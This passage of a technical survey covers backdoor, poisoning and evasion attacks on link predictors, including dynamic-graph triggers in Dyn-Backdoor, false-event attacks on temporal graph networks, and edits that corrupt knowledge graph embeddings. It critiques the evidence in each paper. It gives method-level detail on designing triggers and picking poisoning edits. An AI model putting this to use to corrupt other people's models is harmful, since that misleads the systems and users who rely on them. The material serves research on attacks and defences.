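A high AUC doesn't solve the problem. *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (2026) gives the approximation

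$$\text{AUC} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{mean rank of the missing links}}{\text{number of candidate pairs}}$$

At an AUC of 0.95 on Cora, the missing links rank about 183,000th on average. *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction* (2024) gives a more extreme example, with 100,000 edges and 99.9 million unlinked pairs. A model that ranks a million of the unlinked pairs above every real edge still has an AUC of 0.99 on a balanced test, but only 9% of its top 1.1 million predictions are real edges.

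Real links often fail to rank highly too. For each hidden link, Li and colleagues used simple rules to choose 500 plausible but unlinked pairs that shared one of its endpoints, then ranked the link against them. The GAE had an AUC of 95.08% on Cora in the standard test, but in this harder test it placed only 37.95% of the hidden links in the top ten. Zheng and colleagues' forged links, which scored 0.61 on average against the GAE on Cora, might rank even lower. None of the papers on attacks against static graphs reports where the forged links rank.

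### Attacks that leave the training data alone

Researchers attacked trained link predictors before anyone tried to plant backdoors in them. *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack* introduced the iterative gradient attack in 2018, mainly to hide real links. The attacker trains a GAE on the clean graph and uses gradients to estimate how adding or removing each link would change the loss on one target link. The attacker then makes the most damaging change, recomputes the gradients on the altered graph, and repeats. For each target, the attacker can make as many changes as there are other links attached to its two endpoints.

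The researchers tested it on co-authorships between network scientists, protein interactions in yeast and Facebook friendships. An attack succeeded if it moved the GAE's prediction across the 0.5 cut-off.

| ASR against the GAE | Co-authorship | Yeast | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack, any link | 56.20% | 69.52% | 52.84% |
| Iterative attack, links of one endpoint only | 23.72% | 32.19% | 22.74% |
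| All changes from one gradient | 25.18% | 36.99% | 15.05% |
| Random changes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack needed an average of about 8, 47 and 135 link changes per target on the three graphs, counting each failure as using its whole budget. Hiding a link that already has plenty of support is probably much harder than creating one with a bridge node. Targets with few neighbours were easier to hide. With three changes, the attack hid 67.57% of the co-authorship links with the fewest neighbouring links and 9.52% of those with the most.

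The same changes nearly always succeeded against simpler predictors, including common neighbours. They also worked well against DeepWalk and node2vec, but those models use stored vectors, so these results are closer to poisoning than to evasion.

Attacks on common-neighbour rules can lower a pair's score by removing common neighbours, whereas a bridge node adds one. *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks* (Zhou, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) studies how someone could hide a relationship, for example in a criminal network, by deleting other links. In *Adversarial Robustness of Similarity-Based Link Prediction* (2019), the attacker deletes only links between the target nodes and their common neighbours. If removing a common neighbour lowers a clean predictor's score, it's unsurprising that adding one raises it.

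Later work extended the gradient approach. *GraphAttacker* (2021) found that changing links anywhere in the graph usually worked better than changing only links at the two endpoints. *IGA-LWP* (2026) applies iterative gradients to models that predict the strength of a link. Its altered graphs also misled models the attacker had not used to design the changes.

The closest counterpart to Link-Backdoor that attacks a clean model is SAVAGE, from *Sparse Vicious Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* by Trappolini, Maiorca and colleagues (2022). In its scenario, an attacker wants a trained model to recommend their account to an influencer. They can add fake accounts and change whom the accounts under their control follow, but they cannot edit the influencer's own connections. SAVAGE raises the predicted score while penalizing each fake account and changed link, instead of using every change a fixed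 limit allows. It requires full knowledge of the model, although Trappolini and colleagues report that the attacks also transferred to other predictors. They describe the aim as a place on the recommendation list, but their formula rewards a higher score rather than a higher rank.

### What a planted trigger could still add

The best reply to the clean-model result is that a planted trigger may have practical advantages that the success rate doesn't measure. A preset trigger lets the attacker skip the per-attack optimisation that SAVAGE and the iterative gradient attack require. Bridge nodes offer only part of this advantage, because the attacker has to choose new words for every pair with or without poisoning.

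The rare-word trigger does, since the attacker can reuse the same node for every pair. Planting a backdoor could also make the attack more reliable on dissimilar or well-connected nodes, where the trigger has less effect on a clean model. It could push a forged link much further up a ranking, as the rise from 0.54 to 0.98 in the small example suggests.

Poisoning has its own drawbacks. In the homophily-guided attack, the attacker has to add a bridge node for every poisoned pair before forging any of the links they want. The attacker also has to act before training, and may lose the backdoor when the owner retrains on clean data. A trigger that works on clean models avoids these problems. Both kinds of trigger still need access to the target nodes, which *LiSA* (2025) treats as an unrealistic assumption in attacks that inject fake nodes. LiSA instead adds a separate group of fake nodes designed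 to make a link recommender propose connections to them.

To measure what planting adds, an experimenter would test the same pairs on a clean model and a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger. Suppose the shares of pairs predicted as linked were as follows:

| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 10% | 13% |
| Trigger | 84% | 91% |

These invented numbers give an ASR of 91%. The trigger adds 74 points on the clean model and 78 on the poisoned one, so the planted response accounts for only four points. Another three come from the poisoned model predicting more links even without the trigger.

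The experimenter should test on pairs that were not poisoned and attach one trigger at a time, so that a shared node doesn't become a hub. Repeating training with different random seeds would show whether a gap of a few points is more than chance. Reporting each forged link's rank among all of an endpoint's possible partners would show whether planting the backdoor matters for recommendations.

A fair comparison of the effort each attack takes would also let the evasion attacker add as many nodes and links in total as the backdoor attacker, including those added for poisoning. The comparison should cover different numbers of later targets, because a reusable trigger might be worth the extra effort for a thousand forged links but not for one.

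## How are backdoors planted in models that predict future links?

A dynamic link predictor uses a graph's past to predict its next links, such as who will email whom next week. In the snapshot form, it takes the previous $T$ graphs, $S = \{G_{t-T}, \dots, G_{t-1}\}$, and predicts the whole graph at time $t$. Chen and colleagues published the first backdoor attack on such models, Dyn-Backdoor, in 2021, and it still seems to be the only one.

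The trigger in this attack is a sequence of small changes to links, spread over the snapshots in the window. Suppose Bob emails Carol every week, and the attacker wants the model to predict that he won't next week. Bob hasn't sent next week's email yet, so the attacker can't delete it, but can change a few of the other links recorded for Bob in earlier weeks. If the model learned from poisoned training data that this sequence of changes comes before a week without an email to Carol, it will predict no link.

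The definition of a backdoor stays the same, with a sequence of graphs in place of a single graph, but time changes how an attacker can teach the trigger. A static graph records each pair only once, so relabelling the target pair would be ordinary targeted poisoning. In a changing graph, each window has its own next snapshot, so the same pair provides many training examples. The attacker can add the trigger to some windows and change the link that follows, while leaving the other windows alone. The model can then learn to predict the same link differently with and without the trigger.

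### How Dyn-Backdoor designs a trigger

The attacker starts with a link predictor already trained for 100 rounds and a second network, the generator, that produces candidate triggers. The generator contains a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network for sequences, so the triggers can vary from one snapshot to the next. It outputs one number between 0 and 1 for every node in every snapshot. A single node's links over time have the same dimensions, so the trigger probably rewrites the links of one of the two target nodes.

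The link predictor then processes the window with the proposed trigger in it. Chen and colleagues call this arrangement a generative adversarial network and the link predictor its "attack discriminator". In most such networks, the discriminator learns to distinguish generated data from real data, but this one only supplies predictions and gradients, which the attacker uses to improve the generator.

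The generator's loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{all}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big[f(\hat S_i, E_T)-\hat T\big]^2}_{\text{target link}} + \beta\, \underbrace{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big[f(\hat S_i)-\hat G_t\big]^2}_{\text{whole graph}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of sequences, $\hat S_i$ is a sequence containing the trigger, and $f$ is the link predictor. The first part compares the score of the target link $E_T$ with the state the attacker wants, $\hat T$, which is 0 to hide a link and 1 to create one. The second part compares the whole predicted graph with the backdoored graph $\hat G_t$ at the time of the prediction. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5.

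The second part is meant to preserve the model's normal performance, but it measures errors only on sequences that contain the trigger.

The generator's first proposal can include many links, so the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for each one and keeps only those with the largest absolute values. The maximum number of changed links is $m = \tau N T$, where $N$ is the number of nodes and $\tau$ is 0.05 for hiding links and 0.03 for creating them. Dividing $m$ by the number of snapshots gives the average number of changes allowed in each one:

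| Network | Nodes | Changes per snapshot, hiding | Changes per snapshot, creating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw (company emails) | 167 | 8 | 5 |
| Contact (people near each other) | 274 | 14 | 8 |
| Fb-forum (student messages) | 899 | 45 | 27 |
| DNC (leaked political emails) | 2,029 | 101 | 61 |

Eight changes are few in Radoslaw, where the average employee has 993 links over nine months. But in DNC, the average person has only about 39 links over 575 days, so a trigger with 101 changes in one snapshot would be easy to notice. The limit grows with the number of nodes, so it allows larger triggers in larger networks, even if their members have few links.

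The attacker repeats this process as the generator improves, collecting candidate triggers, and then uses the one with the lowest loss. Suppose the attacker wants to hide a link, and one trigger lowers the link's score to 0.20 with an error of 0.10 on the whole graph. That trigger's loss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09. Another trigger lowers the score to 0.05 but has an error of 0.30, so its loss is about 0.15. The attacker uses the first trigger, although the second hides the link better.

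Dyn-Backdoor also updates the trigger at intervals while the victim model trains. This requires gradients from the training run, as in the white-box version of Link-Backdoor.

### Hiding and creating links in four networks

Chen and colleagues attacked five models: DDNE, DynAE, DynRNN, DynAERNN and E-LSTM-D. Each predicts the next links from a window of past ones, and all except DynAE use recurrent layers, which process the graph snapshots in order. None is a graph convolutional network, so the common-neighbour formula that helps explain attacks on static graphs doesn't apply directly.

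The researchers chose 100 target links. They tried to hide 50 that clean models scored above 0.9 and to create 50 that clean models scored below 0.1. These were demanding targets because none had a clean score close to the cut-off.

Dyn-Backdoor's headline attack success rate (ASR) is over 90%, and it usually did better than three simpler attacks. One used random links, another used gradients from a single point in training, and the third used the generator only once instead of updating the trigger. The exception was hiding links in the DNC dataset with DynRNN as the victim model, where Dyn-Backdoor had an ASR of 45.50% and the simpler gradient attack reached 97.00%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generator has trouble finding triggers in a large, sparse network. The gradient attack's success shows that DynRNN was vulnerable, so Dyn-Backdoor did worse because it failed to find effective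 triggers.

Creating links was easier than hiding them, even with smaller triggers. For example, the attack success rate for creating links reached 100% against the E-LSTM-D model on the Fb-forum dataset. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because unlinked nodes have fewer shared neighbours whose links could interfere with the trigger.

Successful attacks often changed a link's score substantially. On Radoslaw, forged links had average scores between 0.73 and 0.99, depending on the model, while most of Link-Backdoor's forged links on static graphs scored only about 0.6. Successfully hidden links in DDNE had an average score of 0.0002.

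### When the attacker designs the trigger on another model

Chen and colleagues also designed triggers on one model and used them to poison another. These are the ASRs for hiding links on Radoslaw, with the diagonal showing attacks that used the same model for both:

| Trigger designed on | DDNE | DynAE | DynRNN | DynAERNN | E-LSTM-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDNE | 100% | 94.66% | 92.21% | 26.91% | 43.60% |
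| DynAE | 99.15% | 99.96% | 91.70% | 26.82% | 25.49% |
| DynRNN | 97.80% | 95.00% | 97.19% | 41.93% | 23.98% |
| DynAERNN | 84.97% | 36.16% | 53.59% | 63.40% | 14.62% |
| E-LSTM-D | 95.43% | 73.07% | 85.33% | 34.34% | 74.99% |

When triggers were designed on the model they attacked, the average attack success rate was 87%, but hiding links in DynAERNN worked only 63.40% of the time. When triggers were designed on a different model, the average fell to 62%, and the success rate was at most 41.93% against DynAERNN and 43.60% against E-LSTM-D. For creating links, the average fell from 92% to 79%.

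Link-Backdoor lost less than three points on average when Zheng and colleagues moved it between static models, so access to the victim model seems to matter much more for dynamic models. The difference may also arise because the five dynamic models are less alike than the static ones, most of which shared an encoder and a decoder.

The victim model's design affected the results more than the source of the trigger did. DDNE was easy to attack with triggers from any of the other models. Triggers designed on E-LSTM-D worked better against DDNE, at 95.43%, than against E-LSTM-D itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that DynAERNN and E-LSTM-D resist attacks better because their additional layers disperse the trigger's effect. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of layers separately.

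The paper's discussion of these results overstates the attack's success. It reports an ASR of 63% against DynAERNN for triggers designed on DDNE, but the results table lists 26.91% for that combination. The 63% appears to come from the attack that used DynAERNN as both source and victim.

### Each backdoor controls one chosen link

Dyn-Backdoor optimises each trigger for a particular target link, because the generator's loss contains that link, rather than producing a universal trigger. The attacker trains the victim model to respond to that trigger. The reported attack success rate therefore doesn't measure how often one trigger works on 100 different pairs.

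With Dyn-Backdoor, the attacker can reuse a trigger for its chosen link at different times. To control a second link, the attacker would probably have to design another trigger and poison the training data again. This makes Dyn-Backdoor less flexible than Sun and colleagues' attack on static graphs, which uses a reusable shared node.

Because the attack controls a single link, it is also hard to distinguish from targeted poisoning. Chen and colleagues report that the backdoored models' AUC on clean data stayed close to that of clean models, but, as on static graphs, a permanent change in the prediction for one link would barely affect AUC. They did not measure the backdoored model's score for the target link without the trigger.

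Some of Dyn-Backdoor's success may not require poisoning. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attack that made an already trained DDNE model mispredict by changing a few links in different snapshots. DDNE was also highly vulnerable to Dyn-Backdoor, which builds its triggers from the same kind of gradient information. Testing the triggers on a model trained without poisoned data would be especially useful because the generator optimises each trigger for its exact target.

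### When in the sequence should the changes come?

An early change to a dynamic graph can influence every later step of a recurrent model, but its effect may have mostly faded by the time of the prediction. Budi and Amagasa (2026) studied this trade-off in *Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs* with an attack called TIDGA, which has no trigger and is designed to lower accuracy on many links at once.

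TIDGA uses gradients to choose which links to add or delete, and gives more weight to earlier snapshots and to snapshots whose links tend to persist. Budi and Amagasa tested two models that combine graph convolution with an LSTM. In EvolveGCN-O, the LSTM updates the convolution's weights from one snapshot to the next, so an early change can affect how the model processes all later graphs. In GC-LSTM, the convolution's weights stay fixed over time, and the LSTM updates the node vectors instead.

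Changing 50 links on Radoslaw reduced AUC by 60.10% of its clean value for EvolveGCN-O and by 15.79% for GC-LSTM. Weighting the changes toward early snapshots helped against EvolveGCN-O on this network but not against GC-LSTM. On Reddit, a much larger network, the weighting slightly weakened the attack against EvolveGCN-O. The gradients there favoured late changes so strongly that 70.2% of the changes were still in late snapshots.

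A 60.10% fall in AUC would leave even a perfect model with an AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The attack could achieve this partly because its loss uses the true links in the final snapshot, which a real attacker wouldn't know yet. The paper describes the attack as poisoning but says the victim models trained on clean snapshots, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from training.

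These results suggest that no single position in the window is best for a trigger. Dyn-Backdoor does not need to choose one, because its generator covers every snapshot and it uses gradients to select which changes to keep.

### Graphs recorded as a stream of events

Snapshots omit the order of events within each interval. Continuous-time models instead process events one at a time, where an event $(u, v, t)$ is an interaction between nodes $u$ and $v$ at time $t$. The main example in the attack literature is the Temporal Graph Network (TGN).

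TGN keeps a memory vector $s_u$ for every node. When $u$ interacts with $v$, the model updates this vector:

$$s_u^{\text{new}} = \text{GRU}\big(s_u,\ [\,s_u,\ s_v,\ \Phi(\Delta t),\ e_{uv}\,]\big)$$

The brackets hold the message from $v$ to $u$, which consists of both nodes' memories, an encoding $\Phi$ of the time since $u$'s last update, and any features of the event. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a small network that combines the message with the old memory. To predict a link, TGN combines each node's memory with information from its past neighbours, and a classifier scores the two resulting vectors.

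A false event can therefore do harm by changing the model's parameters if it's in the training data, and by changing the memories the model uses if it comes before a prediction.

*Spear and Shield* (Lee, Lee and Shin, 2023) introduced T-Spear, a poisoning attack that adds false events before training to make the model worse at predicting links in general. It isn't a backdoor, because it has no trigger and no chosen target link.

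The attacker first trains a surrogate TGN and draws times for the false events from the distribution of real event times. For each time, the attacker connects pairs of recently active nodes to which the surrogate assigns a very low probability of interacting. The least likely pairs often involve the same few nodes, so T-Spear uses a matching algorithm to spread the events across many nodes. These rules and a limit on the total number of events are meant to make the attack hard to notice.

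Lee and colleagues tested TGN and three other models on four datasets, adding three false events for every ten real ones. They measured MRR by ranking each real link among 100 random alternatives. These are the results for TGN, with MRR multiplied by 100:

| Dataset | Clean | Random false events | T-Spear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 66.0 | 60.0 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 55.4 | 48.2 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
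| Bitcoin | 48.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 |

Across all models and datasets, T-Spear lowered MRR by 18.9% on average, while adding random events lowered it by 14.7%. Most of the damage therefore came from adding so much false data, and choosing the events carefully added only about four percentage points. Lee and colleagues also propose T-Shield, a defence that filters out suspicious events during training.

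T-Spear adds false events to the training, validation and test data, so some of the damage may come from corrupted memories at prediction time rather than from what the model learned. In *LoReTTA*, Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025) criticise tampering with validation and test data as unrealistic and give their own attacker access only to the training data.

LoReTTA, which needs no surrogate model, removes events that seem important and replaces them with false ones, while keeping each node's number of links roughly the same. Pal and colleagues report an average drop of 29.47% at the same 30% rate of changes, and they found LoReTTA more damaging than T-Spear when both poisoned only the training data. The attack in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (Jeon, Li and colleagues, 2025) also adds and deletes events, concentrating on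 nodes that connect different parts of the graph or are quickly gaining links. It lowered MRR by up to 35.55%. Like T-Spear, LoReTTA and this attack reduce general accuracy and have no trigger.

Dyn-Backdoor changes past snapshots to alter the model's prediction of the next one, and Budi and Amagasa's results on EvolveGCN-O suggest that early changes can matter a great deal. Pal and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that changes to a snapshot affect only that snapshot, which would make snapshot attacks fundamentally weaker than attacks on event streams. They are right, however, that a snapshot attack doesn't give its changes exact times, so an attacker must adapt it before applying it to an event stream.

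### What a continuous-time backdoor would need

No backdoor attack on link prediction in continuous-time graphs seems to have appeared by December 2026. Jeon and colleagues' review of attacks on temporal graphs includes no backdoors, but this is weak evidence because it also leaves out Dyn-Backdoor.

In principle, an attacker could use a short pattern of events as the trigger. For example, A and B might each interact with a third node within a minute, followed by a false interaction between A and B. After enough examples, the model could learn to predict a link whenever the first two events occur. Hiding a link would probably be harder, because TGN, like the static graph auto-encoder, samples its negatives at random.

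The trigger's effect on a node's memory would also have to last until the prediction. If the node retained 70% of its old memory after each new event, only about 3% of the trigger's original contribution would remain after ten events. The retention rate varies in real GRUs, but the attacker would still need to activate the trigger shortly before the prediction or find a way to make its effect persist.

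In *MemFreezing*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how long the effects of attacks on finished models last when the attacker knows the graph only up to the time of the attack and real events continue afterwards. They found that the effects of earlier attacks soon disappeared.

One attack adds false nodes or events that push the memories of connected nodes towards similar, stable values. Each node then receives messages that resemble its own memory, so later updates change it less. The attack also simulates future neighbours so that the effect can spread to nodes that join later. It kept accuracy more than 10% lower over time.

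MemFreezing shows that a change to a model's memory can outlast many later events, though it doesn't poison training or give the attacker control over a chosen link. The same method may not suit a backdoor, because a frozen memory responds less to new events, which could include the events that make up a trigger.

Two recent backdoor attacks address parts of this problem for other kinds of output. *BadGCL* (2026) attacks node classifiers that keep learning as new data arrive, and aims to make the backdoor persist through these updates. It attaches a small group of nodes to a target node, and optimises both their features and the links between them. *Beyond Immediate Activation* attacks models that forecast several time series. Its trigger encodes where in the forecast the attacker's pattern should appear, so the effect can come after a delay. An attack on future links could similarly choose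 when a false link appears, but the model would have to output a link between two particular nodes.

### Knowledge graphs with dates

A temporal knowledge graph adds a time to each fact. *Selective Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2024) writes such a fact as $(s, r, o, t)$, for subject, relation, object and time. A forecasting query leaves one entity blank, as in $(s, r, ?, t)$, and the model predicts it from earlier facts.

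There seem to be no published backdoor or poisoning attacks on these forecasting models. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting under Distribution Shifts* (2026) says that even their resistance to ordinary changes in the data has received little study, and that it is unclear what patterns the models rely on.

*CID-TKG* (2026) tests robustness by adding random noise to the entity vectors of three trained models and measuring the effect on ICEWS14s, a dataset of political events. At a noise level of 0.11, MRR fell by 30.04% for the paper's own model and by 44.37% and 55.54% for the other two. These results are a poor guide to the effect of false facts, because random noise isn't chosen to push a particular answer up or down, as an attacker's changes would be.

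The way forecasters use past answers may offer a simpler route for planting a backdoor. *TKGB* (2026) found that 43.1% of test queries in the ICEWS14 dataset had between one and ten different past answers, as did 73.7% in a dataset drawn from the YAGO knowledge base. For these queries, a model can do well on Hits@10 just by repeating all the past answers.

Suppose a minister has visited six countries, and a model must predict which country the minister will visit next. A model that only repeats history would put all six in its top ten. If an attacker added one false visit to a seventh country, that country would also enter the top ten, without any trigger. If the model takes past facts as input when it makes a prediction, the attack might work without the model training on the false visit. Real models also weigh how recent and how frequent past events are, so an attacker would probably need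 more than one false event to move the false answer to first place.

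## How can a few added or deleted facts change what a knowledge graph embedding predicts?

An attacker can make a knowledge graph embedding rank a true fact lower without changing that fact. The attacker adds or deletes a few other facts about an entity. When the owner retrains the model, the entity's vector changes, and so do the model's predictions about it. This is targeted poisoning, so the attacker needs no trigger.

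Two groups published such attacks in 2019, Zhang and colleagues in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* and Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*. Each group described its work as the first of its kind. Both attacks assume an attacker who can read the training graph and the model's learned vectors but can change only the graph. Most of the later methods described here make the same assumption.

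### Moving an entity by editing its facts

Zhang and colleagues' direct attack edits facts about one of the target fact's two entities. It doesn't try to change the relation's vector, because that vector depends on too many facts to change easily. Freebase, for example, has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 relation types.

The attacker first finds the direction in which moving the head entity's vector $\mathbf h$ would lower the target's plausibility $f$ fastest, and chooses a small shift $\epsilon^*$ in that direction. Then the attacker scores every candidate fact $(\mathbf h, \mathbf r_j, \mathbf t_j)$ by how much better it would fit after the shift:

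$$\eta^{+} = f(\mathbf h+\epsilon^*, \mathbf r_j, \mathbf t_j) - f(\mathbf h, \mathbf r_j, \mathbf t_j)$$

The attacker adds the facts with the highest scores. For deletions, the sign is reversed, so the best facts to delete are those that fit well now and would fit badly after the shift. (The original formulas also give the two terms adjustable weights.)

In the earlier TransE example, Marie Curie is at (0.8, 0.6), Warsaw is at (0.6, 0.8) and *bornIn* is (−0.3, 0.3). Suppose the training data don't record where Curie was born, and the model has to predict it. Curie plus *bornIn* gives (0.5, 0.9), which is 0.2 from Warsaw. The next closest candidate is Paris, at (0.28, 0.96), which is 0.28 away.

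The point (0.5, 0.9) is slightly to the left of Warsaw and slightly above it. Moving Curie further left and up therefore increases the distance to Warsaw fastest. Say the attacker aims for a shift of (−0.2, 0.2), which would put Curie at (0.6, 0.8). With a second relation, *workedIn* = (−0.6, 0.2), and Oslo at (0, 1), three candidates score as follows:

| Candidate fact | Distance now | Distance after the shift | Score for adding it |
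|---|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, workedIn, Oslo) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| (Marie Curie, workedIn, Paris) | 0.24 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| (Marie Curie, workedIn, Cairo) | 2.00 | 2.40 | −0.40 |

The attacker adds the false fact about Oslo. If the graph contains the true fact about Paris, deleting it would also help a little, because training on that fact limits how far Curie's embedding can move.

When the owner retrains the model, TransE shortens the distance of 0.4 for the Oslo fact, which moves Curie's embedding left and up. If it moved enough to close that distance completely, the distance for a birth in Warsaw would grow from 0.2 to 0.6, and the distance for Paris would shrink to 0.16. But Paris ranks above Warsaw long before then, once Curie's embedding has moved by more than 0.02 in each coordinate.

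How far Curie actually moves depends on how many other facts mention her. If training used squared distances and no negative examples, her best position would be the average of the positions that suit each of her facts, so adding one fact to $n$ old ones would move her $1/(n+1)$ of the way toward the position that suits the new fact. An average entity appears in about four training facts in WN18RR and about 37 in FB15k-237, the two graphs that most later attacks use. With four facts, a single addition moves Curie by 0.04 in each coordinate, and Paris wins. With 37, the attacker would need five equally good additions to get that result.

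Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 randomly chosen test facts in each of two graphs, FB15k and WN18. WN18 comes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The victims were TransE, TransR (which first projects entities into a separate space for each relation) and RESCAL (which multiplies entity vectors by a full matrix for each relation). They allowed one deletion or six additions per target on WN18, and four deletions or eight additions on FB15k. These are the MRRs of the target facts:

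| Graph and model | Clean | Random deletions | Chosen deletions | Random additions | Chosen additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18, TransE | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

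On WN18, one well-chosen deletion did more damage than six well-chosen additions. On FB15k, where entities have more facts, both attacks were much weaker, and the chosen additions against TransE did no better than random ones. Small differences in these results mean little, because random deletions appeared to raise TransE's Hits@10 on FB15k from 49% to 54%.

### Reaching the target through its neighbours

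Someone checking the facts about Marie Curie might notice a false claim that she worked in Oslo. Zhang and colleagues' indirect attack avoids this risk by editing facts about other entities. If the graph records that Marie Curie married Pierre Curie, TransE is trained to keep their vectors one *marriedTo* step apart, so moving Pierre's vector left and up pulls Marie's in the same direction.

The attacker traces paths outward from the target entity, calculates how the embedding of each entity on the path should shift, and adds or deletes facts about the last one. The influence weakens along the path because each entity's other facts also constrain its embedding. The attacker therefore prefers paths whose entities have few facts, and especially avoids paths that include a well-connected entity.

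Indirect attacks need far more edits than direct ones and lower the MRR less. For TransE on WN18, 20 indirect additions per target lowered the MRR from 0.39 to 0.32, while six direct additions lowered it to 0.21. Five indirect deletions lowered it to 0.35, compared with 0.11 for one direct deletion. On FB15k, 60 indirect additions per target lowered it from 0.26 to 0.23.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these attacks are hard to detect because the number of facts a checker must inspect grows exponentially with path length. But their experiments used only paths of length one, so checking the target's immediate neighbours would have covered every edited entity.

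### Estimating an edit's effect without retraining

The most reliable way to choose an edit would be to try each one, retrain the model and see how its prediction for the target changes, but this is far too slow. YAGO3-10, a graph of real-world facts with 123,170 entities and 37 relations, offers about 4.5 million possible additions for a single target, even if each must share the target's tail. Pezeshkpour and colleagues developed CRIAGE to estimate the effect of an edit without retraining.

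CRIAGE applies to models such as DistMult, whose score is the inner product of the tail's vector with a vector $\mathbf z$ computed from the head and relation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues assume that an added fact with the same tail moves only the tail's vector. They then approximate where that vector would settle after retraining, which gives the estimated change in the target's score:

$$\Delta = \mathbf z\,(1-\varphi)\,\big(H+\varphi(1-\varphi)\,\mathbf z'^{\top}\mathbf z'\big)^{-1}\,\mathbf z'^{\top}$$

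Here $\mathbf z'$ is the row vector for the added fact's head and relation, and $\varphi$ is the probability that the current model gives that fact. An unlikely fact has more effect because training has to change the vectors more to fit it. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly the existing facts constrain the tail's vector.

With one-dimensional vectors, suppose $z = 1$, $z' = -1$ and $\varphi = 0.1$. If $H$ is 4, the target's score changes by $-0.9/4.09 = -0.22$. If the tail appears in many more facts, so that $H$ is 40, the change is only $-0.02$.

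To avoid scoring millions of candidates, the attacker uses gradients to find the vector $\mathbf z'$ that would lower the target's score most. A second neural network then translates this vector back into an actual head and relation. On known pairs, the network recovered both correctly 89.5% to 98% of the time.

On two very small graphs, CRIAGE ranked candidate edits almost as they ranked after real retraining, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then attacked DistMult and ConvE, a model that combines the head and relation with a convolutional network, by adding one fact per target. These are the Hits@1 results for DistMult:

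| Attack | WN18, all test facts | YAGO3-10, all test facts | WN18, uncertain facts | YAGO3-10, uncertain facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 37.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random addition | 91.1% | 34.9% | 90.4% | 87.6% |
| Lower the true fact | 86.4% | 29.1% | 81.2% | 58.0% |
| Raise the closest false fact | 79.2% | 27.7% | 74.5% | 50.5% |
| Whichever has the larger estimated effect | 77.9% | 26.9% | 72.7% | 49.3% |

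The paper's headline result, a fall of up to 50.7 points, comes from the 100 "uncertain" facts in each graph that the model ranks first by the narrowest margins, like Warsaw's lead of 0.08 over Paris. Across all test facts, the largest fall was 15.2 points. Even a random addition lowered the result for the uncertain facts on YAGO3-10 by 12.4 points, so careful selection accounts for about 38 of the 50.7.

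CRIAGE did worse in later tests. In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) ran it against DistMult on WN18RR. CRIAGE lowered the targets' MRR from 0.90 to 0.87, slightly less than random additions, which lowered it to 0.86.

### Finding the facts a prediction depends on

Researchers often explain a model's prediction by finding the training examples that influenced it most. An attacker can use the same methods to decide what to delete. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, tested three families of these methods, allowing one edit per target, chosen from the facts that share an entity with it.

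**Instance similarity** compares the vectors of two facts. DistMult's score for Curie's birth in Warsaw was 0.48 + 0.96 = 1.44, and keeping the two terms separate gives the fact a vector, (0.48, 0.96). The attacker deletes the training fact whose vector is most similar to this one, which can depend on how similarity is measured. For example, one training fact might have the vector (0.24, 0.48), which points in the same direction, and another might have (2, 0). The inner product is higher for the second, 0.96 to 0.58, because its vector is longer. Cosine similarity ignores length and is higher for the first.

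**Gradient similarity** compares how training on each of two facts would change the model's parameters. A training fact that would change them in a similar direction to the target fact has probably helped the model predict the target.

**Influence functions** also account for the curvature of the loss, much as $H$ does in CRIAGE, but across all the model's parameters. They take about one extra round of training per target.

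To attack by adding a fact, the attacker finds the most influential fact, copies it, and replaces one of the copy's two entities with the entity least similar to the one replaced. The altered copy is meant to counteract the influential fact.

The researchers attacked DistMult, ConvE, TransE and ComplEx, a version of DistMult with complex numbers that can give a fact and its reverse different scores. They used WN18RR and FB15k-237, which are versions of WN18 and FB15k without relations that merely reverse another relation. For each model and graph, they chose 100 test facts that the clean model ranked first, so the MRR always started at 1.00. In the table, the first number is the MRR after the more damaging kind of random edit, and the second is the MRR after the best of the seven attribution measures:

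| Model | WN18RR, one deletion | WN18RR, one addition | FB15k-237, one deletion | FB15k-237, one addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| ComplEx | 0.85 / 0.28 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| ConvE | 0.82 / 0.17 | 0.99 / 0.88 | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.58 |
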